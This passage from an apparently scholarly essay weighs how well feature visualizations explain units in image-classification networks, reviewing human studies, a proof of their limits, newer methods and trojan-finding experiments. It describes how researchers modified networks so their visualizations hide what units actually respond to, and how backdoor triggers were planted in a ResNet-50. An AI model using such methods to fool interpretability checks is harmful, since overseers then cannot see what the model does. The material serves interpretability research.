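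People scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%; 2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%; 1,840 trials, 46 participants). The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the calculation treats every trial as independent although each person answered many. Even so, elimination clearly works for ResNet-50, and it works better there than for ViT-B/32.

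It is debatable whether elimination is cheating, because someone who notices that corn never excites a unit has learned something about it. But researchers who call a unit a curve detector or a car detector are claiming to know what excites it, and the list of things that don't is nearly endless. Colin and colleagues are right that the score mixes these two kinds of knowledge, in proportions that differ between networks.

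They argue that subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order of the two networks. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own (27 in the paper), so the transformer looks easier to interpret by this measure.

The reversal depends on the choice of scale. With the formula for $k$ from the occlusion task, people knew the answer in 57.5% of trials for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is a tie. Converting the scores to $d'$ before subtracting puts ViT-B/32 slightly ahead, at 1.06 against 0.99. In bits, ResNet-50 stays ahead, at 0.31 against 0.27. The two baselines also add an error of about ± 3 points to a difference of just over 3, not counting any error in the original scores. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to ignore a three-point difference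 between networks, but weak evidence for the opposite order. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had said that they would care only about differences of ten points or more.

Elimination could be a bigger problem for the comparison between photographs and feature visualizations. Participants given photographs as references also saw weakly activating photographs, while those given feature visualizations saw weakly activating artificial images, which are presumably harder to match with a query photograph. Photographs may have led to higher accuracy only because they made elimination easier.

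The worst case for photographs would be that elimination gave people a baseline of 60% with them and no help with feature visualizations. By the formula for $k$, people in the first experiment would then have known the answer in 80% of trials with photographs and 64% with feature visualizations, so photographs would still lead. Subtracting ten points from the 92% for photographs would leave 82%, the same as the score for feature visualizations, but this removes too much, because elimination adds nothing in trials where the person already knows the answer from the strongly activating images. In the other two samples for InceptionV1, photographs lead by 9 points even after that subtraction. The 60% baseline comes from a different network, and nobody has measured it for InceptionV1.

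The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because two of its four arrangements had no weakly activating references to eliminate with. Photographs led in both, by 73% to 64% when people saw a single strongly activating image, so elimination can't be the whole explanation. The lead grew from 9 points to 19 when people saw nine strong and nine weak images. Elimination may explain part of that growth, but the eight extra strong images may explain it too.

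This evidence is more limited than the rest because it comes from 23 people and one network. The comparisons on seven networks, which make the advantage of photographs look general, all included weakly activating references. Those comparisons are worth repeating without such references.

Elimination is a more serious problem for the claim that feature visualizations help at all. In the online repetition of the prediction task, people who saw feature visualizations scored 65%, only 5 points above what people scored for ResNet-50 with no useful information about what excites a unit. If weakly activating feature visualizations make elimination as easy as weakly activating photographs do, most of the apparent benefit in that sample could come from elimination. People who saw a single strongly activating feature visualization scored 64%, which is better evidence that the images help, because they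 had to rely on what they could learn about the unit from that image.

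## Whether feature visualizations tell people anything exemplars do not

Even if exemplars explain every unit in a network better than feature visualizations do, feature visualizations could still show something that exemplars leave out. The scores discussed so far don't settle whether they do, because most participants saw only one kind of reference image. A researcher can look at both kinds, so the important question is how much feature visualizations add for someone who already has the exemplars.

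Let $p_E$ be people's accuracy with exemplars, $p_V$ their accuracy with feature visualizations, and $p_{E+V}$ their accuracy with both. The human studies mostly measured $p_V - p_E$, which is clearly negative in the prediction task and close to zero in the occlusion task. Added information would appear in a different quantity:

$$\Delta = p_{E+V} - p_E$$

The difference $p_V - p_E$ reveals little about $\Delta$. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, after a correction for guessing, people knew the answer in about 84% of trials with exemplars and 64% with feature visualizations. The published scores don't show how much these trials overlap. If feature visualizations revealed the answer only in trials where exemplars did too, people with both would score 92%, the same as with exemplars alone. If the two kinds of image revealed the answer independently, people with both would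 know it in 94% of trials and score 97%. If feature visualizations revealed the answer in every trial where exemplars did not, people with both would score 100%.

Accuracy also depends on how well people read the images. An ideal reader who sees the query images $Q$ and the exemplars $E$, and then also gets the feature visualizations $V$, learns

$$I(Y;V \mid E,Q) = H(Y \mid E,Q) - H(Y \mid E,V,Q)$$

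bits about the right answer $Y$. This number is never negative, since an ideal reader can ignore a useless picture. People can't always do that, so $\Delta$ can be zero or even negative although the pictures contain something new. The distinction matters here because the researchers behind the circuits work spent far longer on their units than any participant did.

### The case for optimized images

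Feature visualizations might be expected to add information to exemplars because they can help identify what causes a unit to respond. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that optimization separates these causes from things that merely accompany them. They illustrate this with units of mixed4a whose exemplars fit two descriptions. In the captions, they ask whether unit 6 responds to baseballs or to stripes, unit 240 to animal faces or to snouts, unit 453 to clouds or to fluffiness, and unit 492 to buildings or to the sky.

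A later example is unit 409 of mixed4b (4b:409), which responds to photographs of dogs' heads. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked how anyone could know that the unit detects dogs' heads rather than snouts or a type of fur that occurs only on heads. Photographs can't easily distinguish these possibilities because snouts, eyes and head fur nearly always appear together. The feature visualization shows all three arranged roughly as they are on a head, and Olah concluded that the unit responds to the combination.

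In principle, everything recognizable in a feature visualization should be there because the unit responds to it, which is not true of an exemplar. A photograph of a dog contains a snout, eyes, fur and perhaps a lawn, even if the unit responds only to the snout. An optimized image starts as noise, and the program adds a snout only if the beginnings of one increase the unit's activation.

Some of what a feature visualization shows comes from the regularizer. *Feature Visualization* places methods on a scale from no regularization at one end to exemplars at the other. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations, but the images have less to do with the inputs a network meets in use. Stronger regularization makes the images more realistic but brings back the risk of misleading correlations. Making an image more readable therefore weakens the reason for generating it, which is to avoid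 those correlations. The term that favours differences between several images of one unit can also make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear.

Even if the dog-head picture of 4b:409 contains eyes because eyes raise the unit's activation, they might raise it a lot or only slightly, since the program keeps adding anything that increases it. The picture would then show that snout, eyes and fur all contribute, but not how much each contributes or whether the unit would respond almost as strongly to a snout alone. Finding that out requires changing photographs and measuring the unit's response.

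Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't propose replacing exemplars. They grant that exemplars are more diverse and can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, while optimization generally shows only the extremes. They used both to study unit 143 of mixed4a. A single feature visualization showed eyes and downward curves, which wrongly suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set included some without eyes, which suggested that it detected fur, and the exemplars broadly confirmed this. In this case the added information came from comparing feature visualizations with exemplars.

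They also mention that a program can optimize an image for two units together, or search for the change that would make a given image activate a second unit as well. A fixed collection of photographs may contain no suitable example for either purpose. The forced-choice studies tested participants on one unit at a time, so they didn't cover these uses.

### Showing people both kinds of image

The best available evidence on added information is the mixed condition of the occlusion study. Zimmermann and colleagues included it because researchers often look at the two kinds of image together in practice. They hoped that the precision of feature visualizations and the familiarity of photographs would produce higher scores in combination. Accuracy was about the same as with exemplars alone, at 66% to 67%. This suggests a sceptical argument:

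1. If feature visualizations told people something that exemplars don't, people who saw both would predict a unit's behaviour better than people who saw only exemplars.
2. People who saw both did not predict it better.
3. So feature visualizations add little to what exemplars tell people.

The second premise is weaker than it looks because the mixed condition replaced four of the nine photographs with feature visualizations, rather than adding visualizations to all nine. The experiment therefore compared four visualizations with the four photographs they replaced, and the two sets were about equally useful.

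That result has several possible explanations. The last four photographs might have been redundant, in which case the feature visualizations that replaced them were probably useless too. Or those photographs might have helped, and the feature visualizations might have made up for their loss by supplying the same information or different information. A group shown only the other five photographs would have helped to distinguish these cases. If that group had scored 63%, for example, the feature visualizations would have added three or four points to the score with five photographs, but they might still have added nothing to the score with nine.

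People might have learned more if they had seen more than five photographs. In the prediction task, showing people nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs, instead of one strongly activating photograph, improved accuracy by 18 points. But that task was different, and nobody knows how many photographs it took, between one and eighteen, for the improvement to level off.

The possible gain from showing people both kinds of image is also small, and with 50 people per condition, the study could have missed a gain of several points. People scored 60% with no references, and either kind of image raised this by 6 or 7 points. If the two kinds helped on entirely different trials, people given a full set of both would score about 73% or 74%. That is roughly the most one could expect, unless the combination helps on trials where neither kind helps alone, as it did for unit 143.

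Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who saw only exemplars made relatively similar decisions to people who saw both exemplars and feature visualizations. Both groups' decisions differed more from those of people who saw only feature visualizations. Plausibly, the people who saw both kinds of image relied mainly on the exemplars. This supports the sceptic to some extent, since people apparently didn't find the visualizations useful enough to change their answers, but the visualizations may still have contained information that people didn't use.

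The first premise assumes that the occlusion task would detect the information that visualizations add, but the task is badly suited to the kind in Olah's example. The patch is 90 pixels wide and the image is 224, so if a dog's head is 100 pixels across, a patch over the snout also covers most of the eyes. The two query images come from the patch positions with the largest and smallest effects, so participants typically choose between a copy with the head covered and one with some grass covered. Someone who thinks the unit detects snouts will choose the same copy as someone who thinks it detects whole heads. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that patches of a fixed size and shape limit how precisely they can cover the part that matters.

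People were wrong in a third of the trials, which left plenty of room for even coarse information to help. But the blurred photographs, which came close to showing the decisive part, didn't help either. Something other than the choice of reference images seems to have limited people's scores. Perhaps many of these units respond to nothing a person can describe. In a task where no change to the references makes a difference, the failure of this one is weak evidence.

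A better test would show one group nine exemplars, a second group the same nine plus four feature visualizations, and a third group thirteen exemplars. The third group is needed to check whether any four extra images would have helped as much. The error bars of the occlusion study imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 11 to 14 points, so the test would need more people, roughly 110 to 200 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4 points.

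### Photographs as test questions

The prediction task had no condition that showed participants feature visualizations and exemplars together, although Borowski and colleagues suggested testing the combination in future work. The task may also have favored exemplars, because the query images were photographs. Participants could match these to the exemplars using things that often appear alongside what causes the activation, and a feature visualization that shows only the cause lacks those cues.

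Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that natural inputs are the right test because explanations of networks are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of feature visualization often see its independence from natural images as an advantage, since it supposedly allows the visualizations to capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, this precision should have helped people predict responses to photographs, but it didn't.

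This is a good reply to the objection that the test was unfair to feature visualizations as a practical tool. People who want to know which photographs will excite a unit should look at photographs that excite it. But it doesn't show that participants understood the units better. When the query photographs contain the same combinations of things as the exemplars, knowing what accompanies the cause is as useful for prediction as knowing the cause. An observer who knew that a unit responds to snouts and not to heads would do almost no better on the prediction task, because nearly every photograph with one has the other.

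The occlusion task removes part of this advantage because both query images come from the same photograph, and exemplars lost their lead there. Some of their lead in the prediction task may therefore have come from people matching things that merely accompany the cause. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether people saw weakly activating references.

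Knowing which feature causes a unit to respond becomes useful when features that usually appear together appear separately. *Feature Visualization* suggests that dataset-based approaches may be less helpful for understanding what a model will do on different data. A fair test of that claim would use stripes without baseballs, snouts pasted onto other objects, or photographs from an unusual source. The Tübingen studies leave the claim largely untested because their queries were ImageNet photographs, with patches added in the occlusion task.

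### Why a synthetic maximum can mislead

If added information is most likely to matter for unfamiliar inputs, it is important that what a feature visualization shows also holds for other images. The program optimizes towards an image far from any photograph, where the unit can be about ten times as active as it is for its exemplars. The unit may therefore be responding to something different from what activates it in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied this gap with manipulated networks, a measurement on an ordinary network, and a mathematical proof. Geirhos, Zimmermann and Brendel had also worked on both Tübingen studies.

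#### Networks built to deceive

They began by modifying InceptionV1 so that its feature visualizations no longer matched its behaviour. Suppose an output unit responds to feathers with strength $f(x)$ and another responds to doughnuts with strength $d(x)$. The researchers trained a small separate network to recognize whether an image is a photograph or a product of feature visualization, and write its verdict as $e(x)$, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then built a new unit:

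$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\ d(x) - k\,e(x)\big) + \max\big(0,\ f(x) + k\,e(x) - k\big)$$

Here $k$ is a constant at least as large as any activation of the two original units. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the second equals $f(x)$, so the new unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and the first equals $d(x)$, so it responds to doughnuts. Optimization starts from noise, and the small network classifies the image as synthetic at every step, so optimization increases only $d(x)$ and produces an image of a doughnut.

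The deception depends on recognizing synthetic images reliably, which turned out to be easy. After training on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of optimization, the small network classified 99.49% of test images correctly. It let the researchers shuffle the feature visualizations of the whole output layer, or replace them with a painting such as the Mona Lisa. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

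Geirhos and colleagues also found a method that needs no such detector. They added a term to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50. The term stays at zero unless the unit's activation exceeds any level that photographs produce. Feature visualizations push the activation past that level, and the added term then determines what they look like. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical feature visualizations afterward, while the network's accuracy didn't change. A variant worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, but lowered its accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

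These experiments show that a unit's feature visualization can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs. They don't show that this happens in a network nobody has tampered with, and Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly as a proof of concept. They also don't show that exemplars are more reliable. The researchers point out that a lower threshold for the added term would make it affect the most strongly activating photographs too, so a unit's exemplars would no longer show what it usually responds to.

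#### Different paths through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in the unmodified InceptionV1 by making feature visualizations for its output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet category. They chose these units because nobody disputes what they are supposed to detect. If the visualization for the airplane unit shows what matters about airplanes, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of airplanes do.

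They took ten randomly chosen categories, with ten feature visualizations each, and recorded the activations in every layer. For pairs of images, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same activations are relatively large in both. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity of two photographs from the same category and 0 is the average for two from different categories.

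Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between activations for feature visualizations and for photographs of the same category was close to 0. In those layers, a feature visualization of an airplane and a photograph of an airplane produced activations no more similar than photographs of an airplane and a pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

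Being somewhat unlike the training data is not enough to explain why feature visualizations fail this test. The researchers recalculated the two reference levels from other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which has no ImageNet categories. Except in the last few layers, two photographs from the same NINCO category still activated the network much more similarly than a feature visualization and an ImageNet photograph did.

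The measurement still doesn't fully support the conclusion. The correlation compares every activation in a layer (more than 800,000 in the largest) position by position. A feature visualization that repeats a wing in six places will therefore correlate poorly with a photograph that has two wings in the middle, even if the same channels detect both. Comparing only which channels respond, regardless of position, would be a useful check. Another limitation is that the test covers output units, whereas most of the circuits work concerns units in the middle of the network. Feature visualizations for middle units may or may not follow a more natural path through the few layers before them.

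Exemplars pass this test automatically because they are photographs, but passing doesn't show that an image reveals what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network that has only seen cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would activate the network normally and still mislead the viewer about what activates the unit. The test checks whether the network processes an image as it processes natural images. The argument for optimization was that it removes the misleading correlations found in natural images, and the test can't measure that benefit.

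#### What a maximum and a minimum can guarantee

The mathematical part treats a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. It assumes that the viewer has the exact images with the highest and lowest activation and knows both activations, which is more than a real feature visualization provides. The viewer uses this to predict the unit's response to any other image. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses halfway between the two activations will never be wrong by more than half the difference between them.

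Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the two images guarantees anything better. Take any unit $f$ and any rule that turns the images and their activations into predictions. There is always another unit $f'$ with the same extreme images and the same extreme activations for which the predictions $\hat f$ satisfy

$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - \hat f(x)\big| \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

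Two units can have the same two extreme images even if one responds weakly to everything except images very close to its maximum and the other responds strongly to everything except images very close to its minimum. For most photographs, the first gives a very low activation and the second a very high one, so any single prediction is badly wrong for at least one of them. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

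It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network, that training minimized the network's average error, or that the response only ever rises or only ever falls as pixel values increase. For convex functions, the theorem leaves room for a guarantee of a quarter of the range instead of half, but no better. Knowing a limit on how fast the response changes from one image to another can help if the limit is strict enough. Full reliability requires a function that is constant, or a straight line with only one input.

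A version of their proof for two pixels shows why even very simple units cause trouble. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of the pixels, from 0 to 1, and consider the units

$$f_1 = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2), \qquad f_2 = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ both respond most strongly when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and least strongly when the colours are reversed, so their feature visualizations are identical. But when both pixels are white, $f_1$ is 0.99 and $f_2$ is 0.01. The visualization shows that both pixels matter, but not that one matters 99 times as much as the other. The dog-head unit poses the same problem on a larger scale, with a snout and eyes in place of the pixels.

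The theorem's conditions are stricter than a practical user would set. The reading rule has to work for every possible function of the given type, including functions that training would never produce. Errors count on every input, including images of pure static, where nobody needs predictions. The viewer also sees only one maximum, whereas participants saw up to nine different feature visualizations. More images still wouldn't guarantee correct predictions, because two functions can share several peaks and differ elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues say that the result extends to exemplars for the same reason. The result therefore can't explain why people do better with exemplars than with feature visualizations, or show whether one adds to the other.

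They see no contradiction between the proof and the human studies, in which people scored above chance with feature visualizations. Under the theorem, a person can read a particular unit correctly, but for every such unit there is a possible unit with the same feature visualization that the same person would read wrongly. They know of no way for a viewer to tell in advance which of the two a network contains. They add that the prediction task in the studies was easier than the one in the theorem, because the studies' query images came from the extremes of each unit's range.

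Geirhos and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether trained networks contain many of the misleading units, and the human studies partly answer it. If misleading units were as common as reliable ones, people would score about 50% on average, and they did better than that in every sample with the standard query images. For extreme photographs, at least, real units seem to be less misleading than the theorem allows. The theorem's warning looks more relevant for less extreme photographs, where people's accuracy with feature visualizations fell close to chance.

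People may find units easier to interpret when they behave more like linear functions. Geirhos and colleagues expected this because simpler functions are more predictable. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the optimization from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. People scored higher on units whose gradient turned less at the start (rank correlation −0.36, $p = 0.001$). The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a different measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, showed no relationship with human scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the choice of measure.

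Their practical advice is to use feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods such as exemplars. This is close to how Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied unit 143, where they got a possible answer from the synthetic images and checked it against photographs. A feature visualization can also be convenient even when it adds no information to the exemplars. Olah describes using feature visualizations as "variable names" for units, since a picture is easier to remember than "4b:409".

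### Newer ways of making the images

Most of the evidence so far concerns one method from 2017, and a better method might produce images that tell people something exemplars do not. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* to address a weakness of the older method. When they applied the older method to a vision transformer, it produced images with far more fine detail than natural images have, which made them look like static.

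MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The image is the inverse Fourier transform of $r e^{i\varphi}$, where $r$ contains the magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. MACO fixes $r$ at the average for natural photographs and changes only $\varphi$, so fine ripples can never become stronger than they are in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues justify this with psychological experiments in which people recognized objects mainly from phase.

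The newer method also produces a mask for each image. During optimization, the program records which parts of the picture the gradient affects most, and the mask fades out the rest. The mask is meant to keep viewers from reading meaning into repeated patterns and filler. If it works, it addresses one complaint about the older images, that viewers can't tell which parts matter.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes an occlusion test of MACO in which researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: images made with the 2017 method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no reference images. Each reference was a grid of four feature visualizations, and there were 19 grids for each of the three methods on each of three networks, or 171 in total. The odds of a correct answer were significantly higher with either version of MACO than with the 2017 method.

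MACO therefore improves on the older images in this task, but there was no exemplar condition. The earlier tie between the 2017 images and exemplars doesn't show that MACO would beat exemplars, because that tie was on InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had tuned the 2017 method. On newer networks that method often produces poor images, so MACO could beat it there without beating exemplars. In the prediction task, exemplars stayed ahead on newer networks even when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tuned the feature visualizations for each unit.

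*VITAL* (2025) presents another method, which aligns synthetic images with the distribution of real ones, and tests it with 58 participants. In one task, people compared feature visualizations with real images. VITAL received about ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) as MACO, which the researchers had chosen as the best existing method for units inside a network. In another task, people saw only the feature visualization and had to work out what the network encodes. The median similarity between their answers and the correct category was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL than with the other methods. VITAL also did best in a forced-choice study modelled on earlier work.

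These improvements make the images much more recognizable, but they don't establish that the images add anything to exemplars. The comparison with real images might even favor synthetic images that add nothing. An image that looked exactly like a unit's exemplars would match them perfectly, but a person who already had the exemplars would learn nothing from it.

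## Whether predicting single units is too narrow a test

The task in the forced-choice studies may be both too easy and too narrow. The query images came from the extremes of each unit's range, so a score of 82% or 92% overstates how well people understand a unit's response to ordinary photographs. But researchers seldom need to guess which of two photographs will excite a unit. They use feature visualizations to form hypotheses, name units and compare them, so the scores may understate how useful the visualizations are.

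Both complaints can be right. A spelling test of short words would overstate how well a pupil spells and reveal little about how well the pupil writes.

If the task is too easy, researchers can use harder query images. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did so, accuracy fell with both feature visualizations and exemplars, so this does not help the case for feature visualizations. Fixing a task that is too narrow requires using other tasks instead, and feature visualizations could beat exemplars on those.

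Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for less extreme query images. They also call their task "only one specific way" to measure how informative an explanation is, and say it can't show how helpful the images are in other applications, such as comparing different networks.

### Making the complaint testable

The argument that the task is too narrow runs as follows:

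1. Researchers use feature visualizations mainly to form hypotheses about units, to name them and to compare them.
2. The forced-choice studies measure only how well people predict which image activates a unit more.
3. Feature visualizations could be better than exemplars for the uses in premise 1 even though they are no better for prediction.
4. So the studies don't show that feature visualizations are worth less than exemplars to researchers.

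The first two premises are fair descriptions, but the argument depends on the third, which is least convincing when applied to hypotheses. Someone who looks at a feature visualization and correctly concludes that a unit detects snouts can also predict that the unit will prefer a photograph with a snout. Participants had to form some idea of what the unit detects to use the references. If feature visualizations led people to correct ideas more often than exemplars did, participants should have scored higher with the visualizations.

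A researcher, unlike a participant, can test a hypothesis and drop it if it is wrong. Suppose exemplars suggest the right hypothesis for 60 units out of 100 and feature visualizations for 40. Participants will do better with exemplars in a forced-choice task. But if testing a hypothesis takes little effort, the wrong ones waste little time, and feature visualizations are still useful as long as some of their 40 units are not among the 60. The forced-choice task can't detect this benefit because participants get one guess and can't test it.

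As it stands, the argument is too easy to make, because a defender of feature visualizations can respond to any experimental task by saying that their real value lies elsewhere. To be testable, the claim has to name a use for feature visualizations and a measure of success on which exemplars could do worse.

Suitable tests are easy to think of. Olah's "variable names" analogy is a claim about memory, so an experimenter could teach people 50 units, using one feature visualization per unit for half of the people and a grid of exemplars for the rest, and check a day later how many units they recognize. To test how well people compare units, an experimenter could ask them whether two units from different networks detect the same thing, and check their answers against how similarly the units respond to a large set of photographs. Exemplars might well do worse on this test, because two sets of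 photographs differ in many irrelevant ways. Testing whether feature visualizations help people form hypotheses would require a network with a known mechanism for people to discover.

A milder version of the complaint is that researchers choose which units to study, while participants were given theirs. Borowski and colleagues checked this in their first experiment by including some units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had presented as especially interpretable. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant with either feature visualizations (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59), and people still did better with photographs than with feature visualizations. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from choosing units well.

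### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Two tasks by Colin and colleagues come closer to what researchers do when they name a unit. In the localizability task, people see reference images for a feature and then click where they think it appears in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither task involves choosing between two images, so people can't answer by elimination.

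The study covered six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that researchers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. The features were directions that a sparse autoencoder found in each model's final representation, not single neurons.

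The researchers drew one photograph at random from each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that mattered most to a model's classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

To score a click, the researchers used a heatmap of the photograph that estimates how much each part contributes to the feature. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

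$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1 and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance level.

They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility measures how well a description matches small crops from the feature's nine exemplars, according to a version of CLIP that places text and images on a common scale. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of some other feature would score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

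| Model | Localizability (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which was trained on labelled data and is the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. A model's performance at classifying or segmenting images did not significantly predict how well people understood its features, though six models are too few to rule out a relationship. People did better with models whose features respond to small, confined regions.

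The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, every model's score fell, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The models' order stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.71).

People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. On average, people were most confident about DINOv2, but it had the lowest localizability and agreement of the six models. A researcher who names features by looking at pictures relies mainly on this kind of confidence, so the weak correlations are a reason to doubt those names, whatever kind of picture the researcher uses.

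The study's implications for feature visualizations are less clear. In both tasks, every participant saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine exemplars, and heatmaps showing where the feature responds in those exemplars. The exemplars were part of the explanation, not a control, so the synthetic image may have helped a lot, made no difference, or hurt performance. Removing it for half of the participants would have directly measured how much information it added.

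Even then, plausibility would be a poor measure of that information. The scoring compares each description with crops from the exemplars, so an accurate description of the exemplars will score well. If the synthetic image revealed something the exemplars don't show, mentioning it would not improve the score and might lower it. The clicks are a better test, because the heatmap comes from the model's response to a new photograph.

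People can do well on the clicking task without understanding the feature. The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying a photograph, and such features often respond to the main object. Someone who always clicks on the main object may therefore score well above 50. The instructions warned participants that the feature was not necessarily about the main object. But in the occlusion task, a rule based on the main object did better than people with no references. Only a group without references could show how well the same shortcut works in the clicking task.

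Random clicking doesn't always average a score of 50 either. If $p$ is equally likely to take any value, the formula gives an average of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which equals 0.5 only when the heatmap's mean is also its median. For a feature confined to a small region, the mean might be at the 70th percentile, and random clicks would then average 0.40. This lowers scores for models with confined features, so it can't explain why people did better with those models.

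### Finding a planted fault

A test of hypotheses needs a known mechanism, which researchers can provide by deliberately planting a fault in a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger is present. They did this by briefly fine-tuning the network on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled.

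The network had four trojans of each of three types. Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Style trojans respond to a texture applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, which made the network answer "ice cream" every time. Natural-feature trojans respond to an object already in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

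The researchers then used nine methods to generate images that might reveal the triggers. For each trojan, participants saw ten images from one method and chose what the images resembled from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and 100 who saw images from all nine.

Four of the nine methods were feature visualizations. Two of these used the spatial-frequency approach of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and two used a small extra network to draw the image. Each approach produced images for the output unit of the wrong answer (such as the bullfrog unit) and for ten neurons in the layer before it. Other methods optimized a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted into other photographs. The most successful of these, robust feature-level adversaries, searched among the outputs of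 an image generator. SNAFUE looked for natural images that the network represents similarly to such patches.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods. The columns for the three types are averages over four trojans each.

| Images shown | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 approach, output unit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 2017 approach, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
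| Extra network, output unit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Extra network, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| SNAFUE (natural images) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With the 2017 approach, which the Tübingen studies also used, people did no better than guessing. So the best-known kind of feature visualization also failed when tested on a use other than prediction. The failure may be partly technical, because the researchers used standard code that sometimes produced only a grey image for the inner neurons and may have needed different settings for a ResNet-50.

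Feature visualizations drawn by the extra network did much better, at 37%. With these images, 97% of people identified the smiley and 83% the fork, but only 1% identified a strawberry patch. That is far below chance, so the images must have looked more like one of the wrong options. A researcher who relied on them would have found some faults easily and been misled about others, and would have had no obvious way to tell which was which.

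Images of the inner neurons were less useful than images of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognize a trigger through many neurons together, and that images of individual neurons often show things unrelated to the fault. The way the researchers chose neurons may also have contributed. They picked those that most increased the score for the wrong answer on validation photographs, most of which contain no trigger, so they may have selected neurons that help recognize bullfrogs in general rather than neurons that respond to a smiley.

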